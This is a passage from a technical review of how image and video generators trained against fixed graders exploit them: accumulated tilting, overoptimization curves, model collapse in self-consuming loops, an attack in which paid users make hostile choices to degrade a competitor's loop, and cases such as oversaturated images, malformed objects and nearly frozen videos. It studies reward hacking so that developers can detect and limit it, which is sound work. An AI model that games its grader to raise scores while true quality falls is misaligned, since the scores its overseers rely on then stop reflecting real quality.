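| After imitation | 0.453 | 44.8% |
| After imitation and GRPO | 0.403 | 48.2% |
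| GPT-6-Astra, not retrained | – | 44.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus, not retrained | – | 24.2% |

The generator alone succeeded on 22.4% of the requests, and repair with the weakest judge raised that by less than two percentage points. The retrained judge did better than much stronger general models, although about three quarters of its training requests came from a set partly modelled on MindBench's categories. Its error is also measured against another model rather than against people.

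A useful judge can still accept many bad pictures. In a separate check on delivered pictures, the deployed judge accepted 24.8% of those that failed the external checklist. Without the alignment score, this false-accept rate rose to 37.1%.

The "RSI" in the system's name stands for recursive self-improvement. Han and colleagues propose using each retrained judge to guide the collection of training data for the next one. They did not run these repeated cycles, so the 9.6-point gain comes from one retraining. Retraining a grader is harder when the generator is also changing, because both the scores and the pictures then change.

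### When to train instead

Selection or repair is often enough when the generator sometimes produces what people want and the number of pictures is modest. It can also make a smaller generator competitive with a larger one. Ma and colleagues ran PixArt-Σ with search, using about 9% of the computation that FLUX.1-dev uses for one picture. Gemini rated the PixArt-Σ pictures 85.6, compared with 84.3 for FLUX without search. In their tests on simpler image generators, however, search could not make up for a very weak starting model.

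Training is the better option when the same improvement is needed repeatedly. Best-of-16 generates 15 extra images for every one it delivers, so after about 20,000 requests it has generated as many extra images as the 307,200-image training run mentioned earlier. Training takes more requests than that to save computation overall, because it also uses computation to update the weights. Training is also better when users can't wait for several attempts, or when success is so rare that search seldom finds it and the generator has to learn from easier prompts.

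A developer can also combine fine-tuning with search. Fine-tuning on the selected samples builds some of the benefit into the weights, and search still works on a trained generator. Ma and colleagues applied search to a version of Stable Diffusion XL trained with DPO. Training had raised its PickScore from 22.39 to 22.54, and search raised it to 23.54. PickScore was one of the graders that chose the pictures, so some of the gain from search may come from exploiting the grader.

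## What many rounds with the same grader lead to, in theory

Best-of-N selection can make a flaw at most N times more common, because every request starts from the same generator. In training, however, each round starts from the generator that the previous round produced, so a bias that does little harm in one round can compound over many. For simplified loops with a fixed grader, the long-run result can be derived mathematically.

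### Accumulated tilting

Suppose that each round finds the best possible trade-off between the grader score $r$ and a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, and that the penalty measures distance from the generator at the start of the round. The solution has the same form as the ideal generator behind DPO:

$$p_{k+1}(x|y) = \frac{1}{Z_k(y)}\,p_k(x|y)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z_k(y)$ rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If the new generator becomes the next reference, the next round multiplies by the same factor again. After $K$ rounds the result is

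$$p_K(x|y) \propto p_0(x|y)\,e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, call this accumulated tilting. Ten rounds with a penalty weight of 1 produce the same generator as one round with a weight of 0.1. So if the penalty's reference moves along with the generator, even a strict penalty in every round doesn't limit the total drift. As the number of rounds $K$ grows, almost all the probability moves to the images with the highest score for the prompt, whether or not that score is accurate.

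An invented example shows how this affects quality. A generator makes three kinds of image for one prompt, and $\beta = 1$. Plain images have a grader score and a true quality of 1.0, and good images have 1.5 for both. Glossy but broken images have a grader score of 2.5 but a true quality of 0.2, and they make up 1% of the output at the start.

| Rounds completed | Plain | Good | Glossy but broken | Mean grader score | Mean true quality |
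|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 1.30 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 18% | 54% | 28% | 1.68 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 3% | 20% | 77% | 2.26 | 0.48 |

The first round raises true quality, because most of the probability that leaves the plain images goes to the good ones. But the ratio of broken images to good ones grows by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, every round. By the fifth round, the grader score has nearly doubled and true quality has fallen by more than half.

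In this example, the KL divergence between one round's generator and the next is at most 0.16, and the five values add up to about 0.54, but the divergence between the final generator and the original is 3.14. A developer who logs only the divergence per round would see small, steady changes.

The same formula shows when true quality starts to fall. For any property $f$ of an image, the change in its average over one round is

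$$\mathbb{E}_{k+1}[f] - \mathbb{E}_k[f] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_k\big(f,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_k\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

The covariance is positive when images with more of $f$ also tend to have a high $e^{r/\beta}$. So a round raises true quality only if true quality and $e^{r/\beta}$ are positively correlated among the generator's current samples. In the example, the covariance is positive at the start and negative after one round, although the grader hasn't changed. This is why a grader can pass every test before training and still cause later rounds to lower true quality.

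### Where the idealization breaks down

In practice, each round stops well short of the exact solution, so it tilts the distribution less than the formula predicts. Many loops also replace the reference only gradually, with a moving average of weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that this slows the tilting but doesn't stop it. They also show that DiffusionNFT has the same tilted distribution as its target when its old generator stays fixed, so updating the old generator after each round lets the tilt build up.

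Another assumption is that $r$ stays the same from round to round, but freezing the grader doesn't guarantee this. Dividing by the group's standard deviation enlarges small gaps in score as samples become more alike, so the tilt can grow faster than the formula predicts.

Zhu and colleagues limit the drift by adding a second KL penalty whose reference is always the original generator. In the idealized loop, a short calculation shows how much this helps. If the second penalty has weight $\alpha$ and the generator after round $k$ is $p_0 e^{c_k r}$, rescaled, then

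$$c_{k+1} = \frac{\beta c_k + 1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

and $c_k$ approaches $1/\alpha$, however many rounds follow. With $\alpha = 1$, the generator in the example never goes beyond the state in the table's second row. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is a tilt of 10, at which 99.8% of the images are glossy and broken. The anchor sets a limit, but only a grader with small enough errors makes a distant limit safe.

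In practice, Zhu and colleagues use the original generator with guidance as the anchor, because the unguided version is much weaker and would pull training towards poor images. They also multiply the penalty by each sample's raw score, so low-scoring samples can change quickly while high-scoring ones stay closer to the original.

### Curves for true and proxy scores

The example assumes a gap between score and quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such a gap in text models. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human ratings would have cost too much. They trained smaller "proxy" graders, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the score from the larger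 model, which they call the gold score.

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The average gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method and grader. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. With invented values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 samples. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold score at 60,000.

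Larger proxies and more training comparisons raised the gold score that optimization could reach. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so a KL value that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other.

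Gao and colleagues also explain why random errors alone can't produce the fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance, then half of any gain in the proxy score is real and half is noise, but true quality never goes down. It can go down if optimization pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the proxy learned from, where a high score no longer indicates quality, as with the glossy images in the invented example.

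The KL penalty seems to have had different effects in the text and image experiments. In the text experiments, it worked like stopping early, because the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved. In the GenEval runs of Liu and colleagues, it preserved image quality at the same training score. One likely reason is that most of the picture doesn't affect the score from GenEval's detector. Many different generators can then earn the same score, and the penalty favours the one closest to the original. Fewer generators would earn the same score from a proxy for overall quality, so the penalty would have less room to help. Gao and colleagues also warn that their text result could depend heavily on the training settings.

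The formulas come entirely from text models. A rise followed by a fall is plausible for image generators too, but a developer can't use the constants from text models to decide when to stop.

### How much a preference dataset can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $D$ the KL divergence that the developer allows, the gain in true quality is at most

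$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{D,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $p$ is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt.

The second term comes from the limited number of responses in the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the best strategy is to pick the best of the $2pM$. The expected maximum of $n$ independent normal values is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above their mean. This ceiling rises slowly with $M$. When $p$ is one half, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 41%. Allowing a divergence much larger than $\ln(pM)$ brings no further gain and risks exploiting the grader's errors.

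The derivation assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, which isn't true of real images. A grader that has learned from pictures of three and four monkeys can usually give a partly informative score to a picture of four parrots. The factor $p$ is a crude substitute for this generalization, and nobody can measure it directly from a real dataset. The formula is also an upper bound on what any method could achieve, so it doesn't predict how far quality falls after the peak.

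Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on $M$ with text graders of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter model. When the labels had no noise, a curve proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ plus a constant explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain, but for the smallest grader, $\ln M$ without the square root fitted about as well. The team selected or reweighted existing responses and never trained a generator, so the tests don't cover the errors that training adds.

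### Why unfiltered loops degrade

Some loops use no penalties or advantages. They generate images, possibly discard some, and train the next generator on the rest as if they were ordinary data. Without filtering, quality usually declines, which researchers call model collapse.

Part of the decline comes from chance. If 1% of a generator's images are watercolours and the next training set has 100 images, that set has a 37% chance of containing no watercolours. The next generator may then stop making them, and nothing in the loop can bring them back. Larger training sets slow this loss.

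Biased sampling causes another kind of decline. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 on a set of real pictures, generated one new picture per prompt, fine-tuned the original model again on the new pictures, and repeated the process. The images began to degrade in the third iteration and were unrecognisable after two or three more. They degraded on all four datasets, which covered cartoons, handwriting, butterflies and faces.

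Of the settings tested, guidance strength mattered most. Strong guidance, at a common setting of 7.5, produced oversaturated colours and repeated patterns, and turning guidance off produced blur. Image quality declined most slowly at 2.5 for cartoons and handwriting, and at 1.5 for photographs. Yoon and colleagues compare guidance to selective breeding because it favours images at one end of a range, so the average shifts a little further each round. Even without a grader, then, the sampler can bias a loop towards certain images, and that bias also accumulates.

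### What selection does to score and diversity

Adding a grader steers the loop toward samples the grader scores highly. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies a loop inspired by image services that offer four pictures and let the user keep one. In each round, the generator draws $N$ samples, and a person or grader picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the sample's score. The next generator trains only on the picked samples.

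With many candidates per choice, this loop produces the accumulated-tilting formula with $\beta = 1$, even though it has no penalty and never computes an advantage. Ferbach and colleagues point out that $t$ rounds are equivalent to one round of KL-regularized training with a weight of $1/t$. The tilt is weaker with fewer candidates, because one round with $N$ candidates per choice can make any image at most $N$ times more common. This limit multiplies over the rounds. With four candidates per choice, a flaw that starts in one image out of 10,000 can reach at most 41% of the output after six rounds, and after seven the limit no longer restricts it.

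They prove that the average of $e^r$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

where $r_*$ is the highest score that the original generator can reach. Progress therefore depends on differences between the scores, and it uses those differences up. In the limit, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero. Under a slightly stronger assumption, the generator converges to the original distribution restricted to the images that score exactly $r_*$.

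How much diversity survives thus depends on how often the grader gives its top score. If it gives that score to every picture with four monkeys, the final generator draws four monkeys in as many styles and settings as the original did. If its scores are continuous and slightly higher for one kind of lighting, the final generator uses only that lighting. Finer scoring speeds up early training but leaves less variety at the end.

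The proofs assume that the generator can represent any distribution exactly and learns from unlimited samples. Real generators share weights across prompts, so training on one prompt changes the outputs for others, and limited samples add the chance losses described above. The proofs also assume that the original generator produces top-scoring images at least occasionally. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* points out that the theory also covers only one isolated model, whereas real models often train on each other's outputs.

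Ferbach and colleagues ran the loop for ten rounds on a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs in ten classes. When the score was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an aeroplane, the output collapsed to aeroplanes, as the theory predicts. They then used the classifier's confidence in whichever class it found most likely. This score isn't tied to any particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the mix of classes in the output became steadily more uneven.

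### Mixing real images back in

A developer can slow this collapse by including real images, or images from the original generator, in every training set. Let $\lambda$ be the number of selected images per reference image. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ still stays above its starting level, and that if $\lambda < 1/(N-1)$, the KL divergence from the reference distribution never exceeds

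$$-\ln\big(1-\lambda(N-1)\big)$$

The condition requires selected images to make up less than $1/N$ of the training set. With four candidates per choice, a training set with 20% selected images has a guaranteed limit of 1.39. With 16 candidates, the guarantee holds only if fewer than one training image in 16 is selected, which leaves little room for improvement.

The guarantee is probably stricter than necessary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, one third of the training images came from the selection, and the classes stayed roughly balanced while the score rose and then levelled off. The loop kept 2,500 of every 50,000 samples. If that means 20 candidates per choice, the guarantee would have held only if at most 5% of the training images came from the selection.

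However, real images don't prevent all degradation. In the unfiltered loop of Yoon and colleagues, FID (Fréchet Inception Distance), a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images, still doubled over six iterations when 90% of the training images were real. The theory leaves out biased sampling and imperfect training, and that loop had both.

### Using two graders in turn

Using more than one grader can also keep some variety. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) analyse a loop that uses one grader for a fraction $q$ of the choices and a different grader for the rest. They prove that, even without real data, the output can settle into a stable mixture of the two graders' favourites.

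When the graders take turns, each keeps reinforcing its own favourites. Adding their scores would not have this effect, because the loop would converge to whatever maximises the sum. With turn-taking, if neither grader reinforces the other's favourites much, the first grader's favourites end up with a share close to $q$. If each grader's score drops by a few points on the other's favourites, the share can differ somewhat from $q$. For example, it settles between 42% and 58% when $q = 0.5$ and the leakage factors, which measure how much each grader still reinforces the other's favourites, are 0.135.

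The proof assumes that the two sets of favourites don't overlap and that every other image loses probability in every round. The second condition rules out compromise images that score well on both graders. Suppose that the loop has settled into the mixture and that an image scores 0.5 below the maximum on both graders. Each grader multiplies the image's share by $e^{-0.5}$ relative to that grader's favourites, and the combined factor is about $2e^{-0.5} = 1.21$, so the image would spread, contrary to the assumption. Overlap may be the more serious problem in practice. Preference graders trained on similar votes can overrate the same glossy images, and alternating between them would not correct a fault they share. The result covers only the balance between the two groups, so variety within each group can still shrink.

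### Hostile or careless choices

A loop that learns from public choices also has to cope with people who choose badly on purpose. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, imagine a company that pays people to pick poor images on a competitor's website. A fraction $\phi$ of the choices follows a hostile score $\tilde r$ instead of the real preference $r$. With many candidates per choice, their update rule implies that the average of $e^r$ changes in each round by

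$$(1-\phi)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(e^{r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r}]} + \phi\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(e^{r},e^{\tilde r})}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\tilde r}]}$$

Careless people who choose at random have a constant $\tilde r$, so the second term is zero, and they slow the loop but don't reverse it. Hostile choices do harm when the covariance is negative, meaning the attackers favour what users dislike. A small group of attackers can also have more influence late in training. As the images become more alike in true quality, the first term shrinks with the square of the remaining spread, while the second may shrink only in proportion to it. Progress can therefore stop well before the maximum.

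Wei and Zhang design attacks on this basis. The attacking company learns what users like from its own customers, then looks for a limited number of choices that, when reversed, make the covariance as negative as possible. They also show that mixing in real data isn't a sufficient defence, because the guarantee of staying above the starting level disappears once the covariance is negative. The theory then allows quality to fall but doesn't prove that it must.

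### Filtering with an imperfect verifier

Selection by preference pushes scores as high as possible. Many loops use a simpler filter, a verifier that accepts or rejects each sample. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, ask how good a verifier has to be for one round of training. In their model, a generator labels examples and gets a fraction $p$ of the labels wrong. The verifier keeps a correct label with probability $\phi$ (unrelated to the fraction of hostile choices) and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. A new classifier trained on the remaining labels is perfectly accurate if

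$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

and always wrong if $p$ is above $p_*$. The threshold is the point at which correct labels make up half of what the verifier keeps. A verifier that keeps 90% of correct labels and 30% of wrong ones has a threshold of 75%, so it can rescue a generator that is usually wrong.

The all-or-nothing result depends on unlimited data and on a simple linear classifier, which follows the majority because it has to choose between two classes. An image generator instead copies the proportions in its training data. Suppose it draws four monkeys 30% of the time and the verifier has the same acceptance rates. Then 56% of the accepted pictures are correct, and ideally the same share of the next generator's pictures will be too. The ratio of correct to incorrect pictures triples every round, so 79% are correct after two rounds and 92% after three. This is accumulated tilting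 again, and it is useful here, but it would favour a fault just as quickly if the verifier accepted the fault three times as often as the correct version.

Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model isn't necessarily a better verifier. They had the language model Llama-2 write news summaries. Training on the summaries selected by the newer Llama-3 gave worse results than training on those Llama-2 selected itself. A verifier has to separate the generator's good outputs from its bad ones, which is a different skill from producing good outputs.

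### Why the limit depends on the verifier

A verifier can add information that the generator never had. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies this over many rounds in linear regression, where the "generator" is a list of numbers $\theta$ used to predict one quantity from several others. The true list is $\theta^\star$. The verifier accepts an example if it is close enough to the prediction from another list, $\theta_c$. The paper calls $\theta_c$ the verifier's knowledge centre, and the distance between $\theta_c$ and $\theta^\star$ is the verifier's bias.

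In the first round, filtering removes some of the random error caused by a small initial dataset, but it also pulls the estimate towards $\theta_c$. The round helps if the reduction in random error outweighs the added bias and enough examples pass the filter. If $s_k$ is the average squared distance between the estimate and $\theta_c$ after $k$ rounds, then

$$s_k \le \rho^{2k}\,s_0 + \text{sampling noise}$$

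for some $\rho$ below one. The noise disappears if the number of accepted examples per round grows without limit. The estimate then converges to the verifier's centre, not to the truth. A stricter verifier gets it there sooner but doesn't change the destination.

Early gains can reverse. Suppose that images should have a brightness of 0, that the generator's average is −0.6, and that the verifier's centre is 0.5. If each round removes a fifth of the distance to the verifier's centre and noise is negligible, the error falls to about 0.05 after four rounds. Further rounds increase it towards 0.5. If the verifier had no bias, every round would reduce the error.

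The theorem does not cover diversity, because the regression model learns only its coefficients and the spread of its outputs is fixed. It also assumes that one correct set of coefficients exists, while people can reasonably disagree about what makes a picture good. Yi and colleagues therefore tested the idea on a small image generator trained on only 500 real images of handwritten digits. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic 10% of the generated samples for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator reached an FID of 21.2 (lower is better), compared with 17.6 for one trained directly on all 60,000 images. Image quality collapsed when the verifier was not used.

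The generator had in effect learned from 59,500 extra images that only the verifier was trained on. With verifiers trained on fewer images, the improvement stopped early or reversed. Gains with the strong verifier also levelled off, partly because it rejected digits in forms that were hard for the generator to draw.

The number of samples per round affects how close a loop gets to its limit. In *Spend Wisely* (2025), Yang, Feng and colleagues prove that a loop with the same number of accepted samples in every round can stay below the highest average score, because sampling noise persists. Increasing the number from round to round lets the loop converge, and exponential growth is the most efficient schedule in the worst case. Later rounds correct early errors, so precision matters most at the end. But the proof treats the score as the goal. With the grader from the invented example, true quality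 peaks after about one round, and using more samples in later rounds would only make the loop produce glossy, broken images more reliably.

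## How trained generators exploit a fixed grader and absorb its tastes

The theory predicts that many rounds with a fixed grader will amplify whatever the grader overrates, but it can't predict what the resulting images will look like. To investigate this, Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro-1B, an autoregressive model with one billion parameters, in four separate runs, each with a different choice of grader: HPS, an object detector called Grounding DINO, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector. Training lasted about 3,000 steps, and the researchers tracked eight measures throughout.

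Training on a single grader mostly raised that grader's score and closely related ones. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score, but the images matched their prompts less well and contained fewer of the requested objects in the right arrangement. The measures in this run began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on the detector or the alignment grader steadily raised that grader's own score, while HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA fell. Three measures that no run trained on, including PickScore, did not rise consistently in any run.

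The images fit these numbers. The generator trained on HPS made vivid, oversaturated pictures with striking backgrounds. Generators trained on the detector or the alignment grader made simple scenes with the requested objects in the middle and little else. All four runs also produced malformed objects, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body that merged into a bear's head.

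Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but objects were still malformed, and colours were still oversaturated because training continued to favour HPS. A second grader can correct the first only if it penalises faults the first one misses. The detector lowers the score when an object disappears, which HPS may not do, but neither reliably lowers it when a figure has a third arm.

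### Graders that miss malformed objects

Hong and colleagues measured this blind spot with the 202 pairs of clean and malformed images mentioned earlier. In the accuracy column, a tie counts as half correct.

| Grader | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Malformed image scored higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| Aesthetic predictor | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
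| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Alignment grader | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

HPS and the detector have similar accuracy, but they would affect training differently. The detector usually ties, but it is right on 46 of the 59 pairs it separates. HPS never ties and is wrong on 94 pairs, so it would often push the generator towards the malformed image. For "a photo of a handbag left of a toaster", HPS gave the clean image 0.23 and the malformed one 0.29. The alignment grader also ranked them the wrong way round, giving the clean image 0.60 and the malformed one 1.0. The aesthetic predictor and MANIQA ranked the malformed image first more often than chance would explain.

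To fill this gap, Hong and colleagues built ArtifactReward, a grader that uses Qwen2.5-VL-7B with its weights unchanged. The model receives an image and a question about whether it contains unrealistic artifacts, and the score comes from the probability it gives to "no". They tuned only the wording of the question, using about 200 labelled images. In each iteration, a language model reviews examples that the grader got wrong with the current question and proposes new wordings, and the procedure keeps the ones that best fit the labels. The first version asked only about artifacts that look unrealistic. One tuned version names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.

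If the tuning images overlapped with the 202 pairs, the 80% figure is too high. Adding ArtifactReward to the training is a better test. The next table shows results on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require some general knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. GPT-4o gave the scores, and higher is better. The 7B columns are for a larger version of Janus-Pro.

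| Training graders | 1B consistency | 1B realism | 1B aesthetics | 7B consistency | 7B realism | 7B aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS and detector | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HPS, detector and ArtifactReward | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.59 |

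Training on HPS alone improved the small generator on all three measures, despite the oversaturated colours and malformed objects. Before training, the small generator was weak enough that even a flawed grader could help. The larger generator started out better, and training on the same grader made it less realistic and slightly less faithful to the prompt, while its aesthetic score rose. A grader that works well on a small trial model can therefore harm the larger model it was meant for.

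Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every run but usually lowered aesthetics somewhat. Some gain in realism on WISE is expected, because it is close to what ArtifactReward measures. Consistency improved much less. ArtifactReward is also a fixed grader with its own errors, and a generator trained against it for long enough could exploit those too.

### Weak graders and prompts with low ceilings

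Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* that less accurate graders are easier to exploit. On two sets of human preferences, CLIP predicted people's choices 60% of the time and HPS 73%, while two newer graders, ICT and HP, reached 88%. ICT and one of the datasets come from earlier work by the same lead author, so the gap may be smaller on other data.

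When a generator is trained on CLIP alone, the damage can appear late. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, and HPS and HP had each fallen by less than 0.1%, so a developer who checked only then would have seen no problem. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3%, HPS was down 2.8% and HP was down 4.4%. A second grader is a useful check only if it measures something the first one neglects. ICT, which Ba and colleagues group with CLIP as a measure of how well the image matches the text, rose by 6.2% over the same 400 steps and would not have revealed the problem.

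Ba and colleagues also point out that some prompts have lower score ceilings than others. The highest score among 50 generated images varied across the 20 prompts they tested. Suppose that good images of a single monkey can score 0.9, but good images of four monkeys can score only 0.7. Training can then push scores for the second prompt above 0.7 only by exploiting the grader. They blame loss functions that subtract every score from the same constant. But the constant doesn't affect the gradient, so the more basic problem is that nothing in the training makes it stop at 0.7.

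Ba and colleagues' method sets a separate target for each prompt. It generates images in advance, scores them with several graders, and uses the images on the Pareto front as targets. An image is on the front if no other image does at least as well on every grader and better on at least one. As a further safeguard for weak graders, GPT-4o compares the current images with examples of early collapse. When it finds a match, the system drops the grader responsible and returns to an earlier checkpoint. They say early detection matters because training is hard to rescue once exploitation is well advanced.

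People preferred this method's images in nearly 80% of comparisons, but only 17% of its samples scored higher than the original generator's on all four graders. If each grader's preference were an independent coin flip, the figure would be about 6%. Average scores can rise on every grader even though few images improve on all four.

### Larger graders and the spread of scores

A developer could also try a larger grader. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built graders with 1 to 26 billion parameters. Each grader compares a new picture with a reference picture for the same prompt, and the score is the probability that it answers "yes" when asked whether the new picture is better. The references are the best of several images the generator made before it was trained with the grader. The researchers used ReFL to train two generators, FLUX.1-dev and ByteDance's Seedream 3.0. Human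 evaluators then checked whether the images matched the prompts.

| Grader size | Accuracy on familiar pairs | Accuracy on pairs from other datasets | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grader | – | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 64.7% | 69.1% | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.4% | 69.6% | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 71.9% | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 74.9% | 71.9% | 73.0 | 81.6 |
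| 26 billion | 78.4% | 80.9% | 73.6 | 84.8 |

FLUX got more than half of its total gain from the smallest grader. Seedream, which started out better, gained less than a point from that grader and more than ten from the largest. This fits the results for Janus-Pro, where the stronger generator also needed a better grader. But larger graders may not always help this much. *SoliReward* (2025), which describes a video grader designed to resist exploitation, reports diminishing returns between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

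Accuracy on familiar pairs predicted the results poorly. It fell by four percentage points between the 2-billion and 4-billion graders, while Seedream's score rose by four points. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on other datasets is the better predictor, which makes sense given the risk of staleness. But the comparison covers only five graders, and Seedream's scores differed by two points between two graders with the same accuracy on other datasets.

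The choice of reference pictures also mattered. Using the best two of 16 candidates as references gave a score of 83.6, while using the worst two gave 80.6. This is probably because almost every new picture beats a poor reference, so the grader's probability of "yes" is close to one for all of them and barely separates better pictures from worse ones.

Wu and colleagues suggest monitoring the variance of scores for signs of exploitation. Measured over windows of 1,000 training steps, the variance almost vanished late in training with the 1-billion- and 2-billion-parameter graders but stayed high with the 26-billion-parameter grader. They interpret low variance as a sign that the generator has settled on a few high-scoring patterns, and high variance as a sign that it hasn't.

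A shrinking spread in scores is a good reason to inspect the images, but it doesn't prove exploitation. The images may have become alike, the grader may have stopped distinguishing between images that still differ, or most prompts may now produce good images. A developer can tell these cases apart by looking at several images for the same prompt and scoring them with a second grader. Random errors in the scores also widen the spread, so a wide spread doesn't prove safety. Because graders use the scale differently, a change in spread within one run is more informative than a comparison between graders.

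### Videos that stop moving

Some of the clearest measurements of exploitation come from video. In *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied generators that edit an existing clip according to an instruction. If the instruction is to change the colour of a walker's coat, the person should keep walking. For each edited clip, the researchers made three copies of the same length but with less motion. One held each picture for two frames, another held each for four, and the third froze the first frame throughout. They scored all four versions on a combination of how well they followed the instruction, preserved the source and kept frames consistent. In 97% of cases, one of the copies scored higher than the original edit.

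The main reason is the score's frame-consistency component, because identical frames are perfectly consistent. Without that component, the figure fell to 62%. Two learned graders, VideoScore and VideoReward, ranked a copy first in 80% and 76% of cases. Choosing at random among the four versions would give 75%, so their overall scores barely reflected the loss of motion. VideoReward's separate score for motion quality was much worse, ranking a copy first 98% of the time. On that score, frozen clips averaged −0.13, compared with −0.65 for the originals. In a study with 25 human raters, 96% of votes went to the original edit over even the mildest copy.

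Training exploited the error when Li, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the video editor UniVideo on the combined score, sending the score's gradient back into the generator. On clips with genuine motion, motion fell by 61%, while the clips matched the prompt better on a CLIP measure. Best-of-N selection caused no comparable loss, probably because the unchanged generator rarely produced a nearly frozen clip to select. The result also depended on the generator. In a test on CogVideoX-2B with only eight source clips, training on the combined score increased motion by 19%, but training on VideoScore reduced it by 42%.

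Text-to-video generators have the same problem. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, found that preference and visual-quality graders can favour nearly static videos. Adding a motion score increased movement and improved the overall VBench result. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) attributes static videos to the exploitation of HPSv3, which scores individual frames. LongCat-Video's developers added a motion grader in response and kept HPSv3 for visual quality.

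But training on a score for motion quality doesn't necessarily produce good motion. *Helios* (2026) trained its long-video generator on VideoReward's motion-quality score. The videos flickered severely, and their semantic and aesthetic scores fell, so the developers left this training out of the final model. The same score had ranked frozen clips above moving ones in the editing study.

A short trial can also make a grader look safe when longer training on it would make the generator worse. In *Diffusion-DRF* (2026), a video generator trained on PickScore soon fell far below its starting performance, but one trained on VideoReward improved at first and then gradually declined, as the theory of overoptimization predicts.

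To repair their grader, Li, Gao and colleagues first checked whether it had the necessary information. They trained a simple classifier on its internal features. The classifier could separate original clips from frozen ones with 96% accuracy, but it reached only 53% on the milder copies, which is about chance. More training on the same features would therefore have been unlikely to help. The researchers gave the grader a second input, the difference between each frame and the next:

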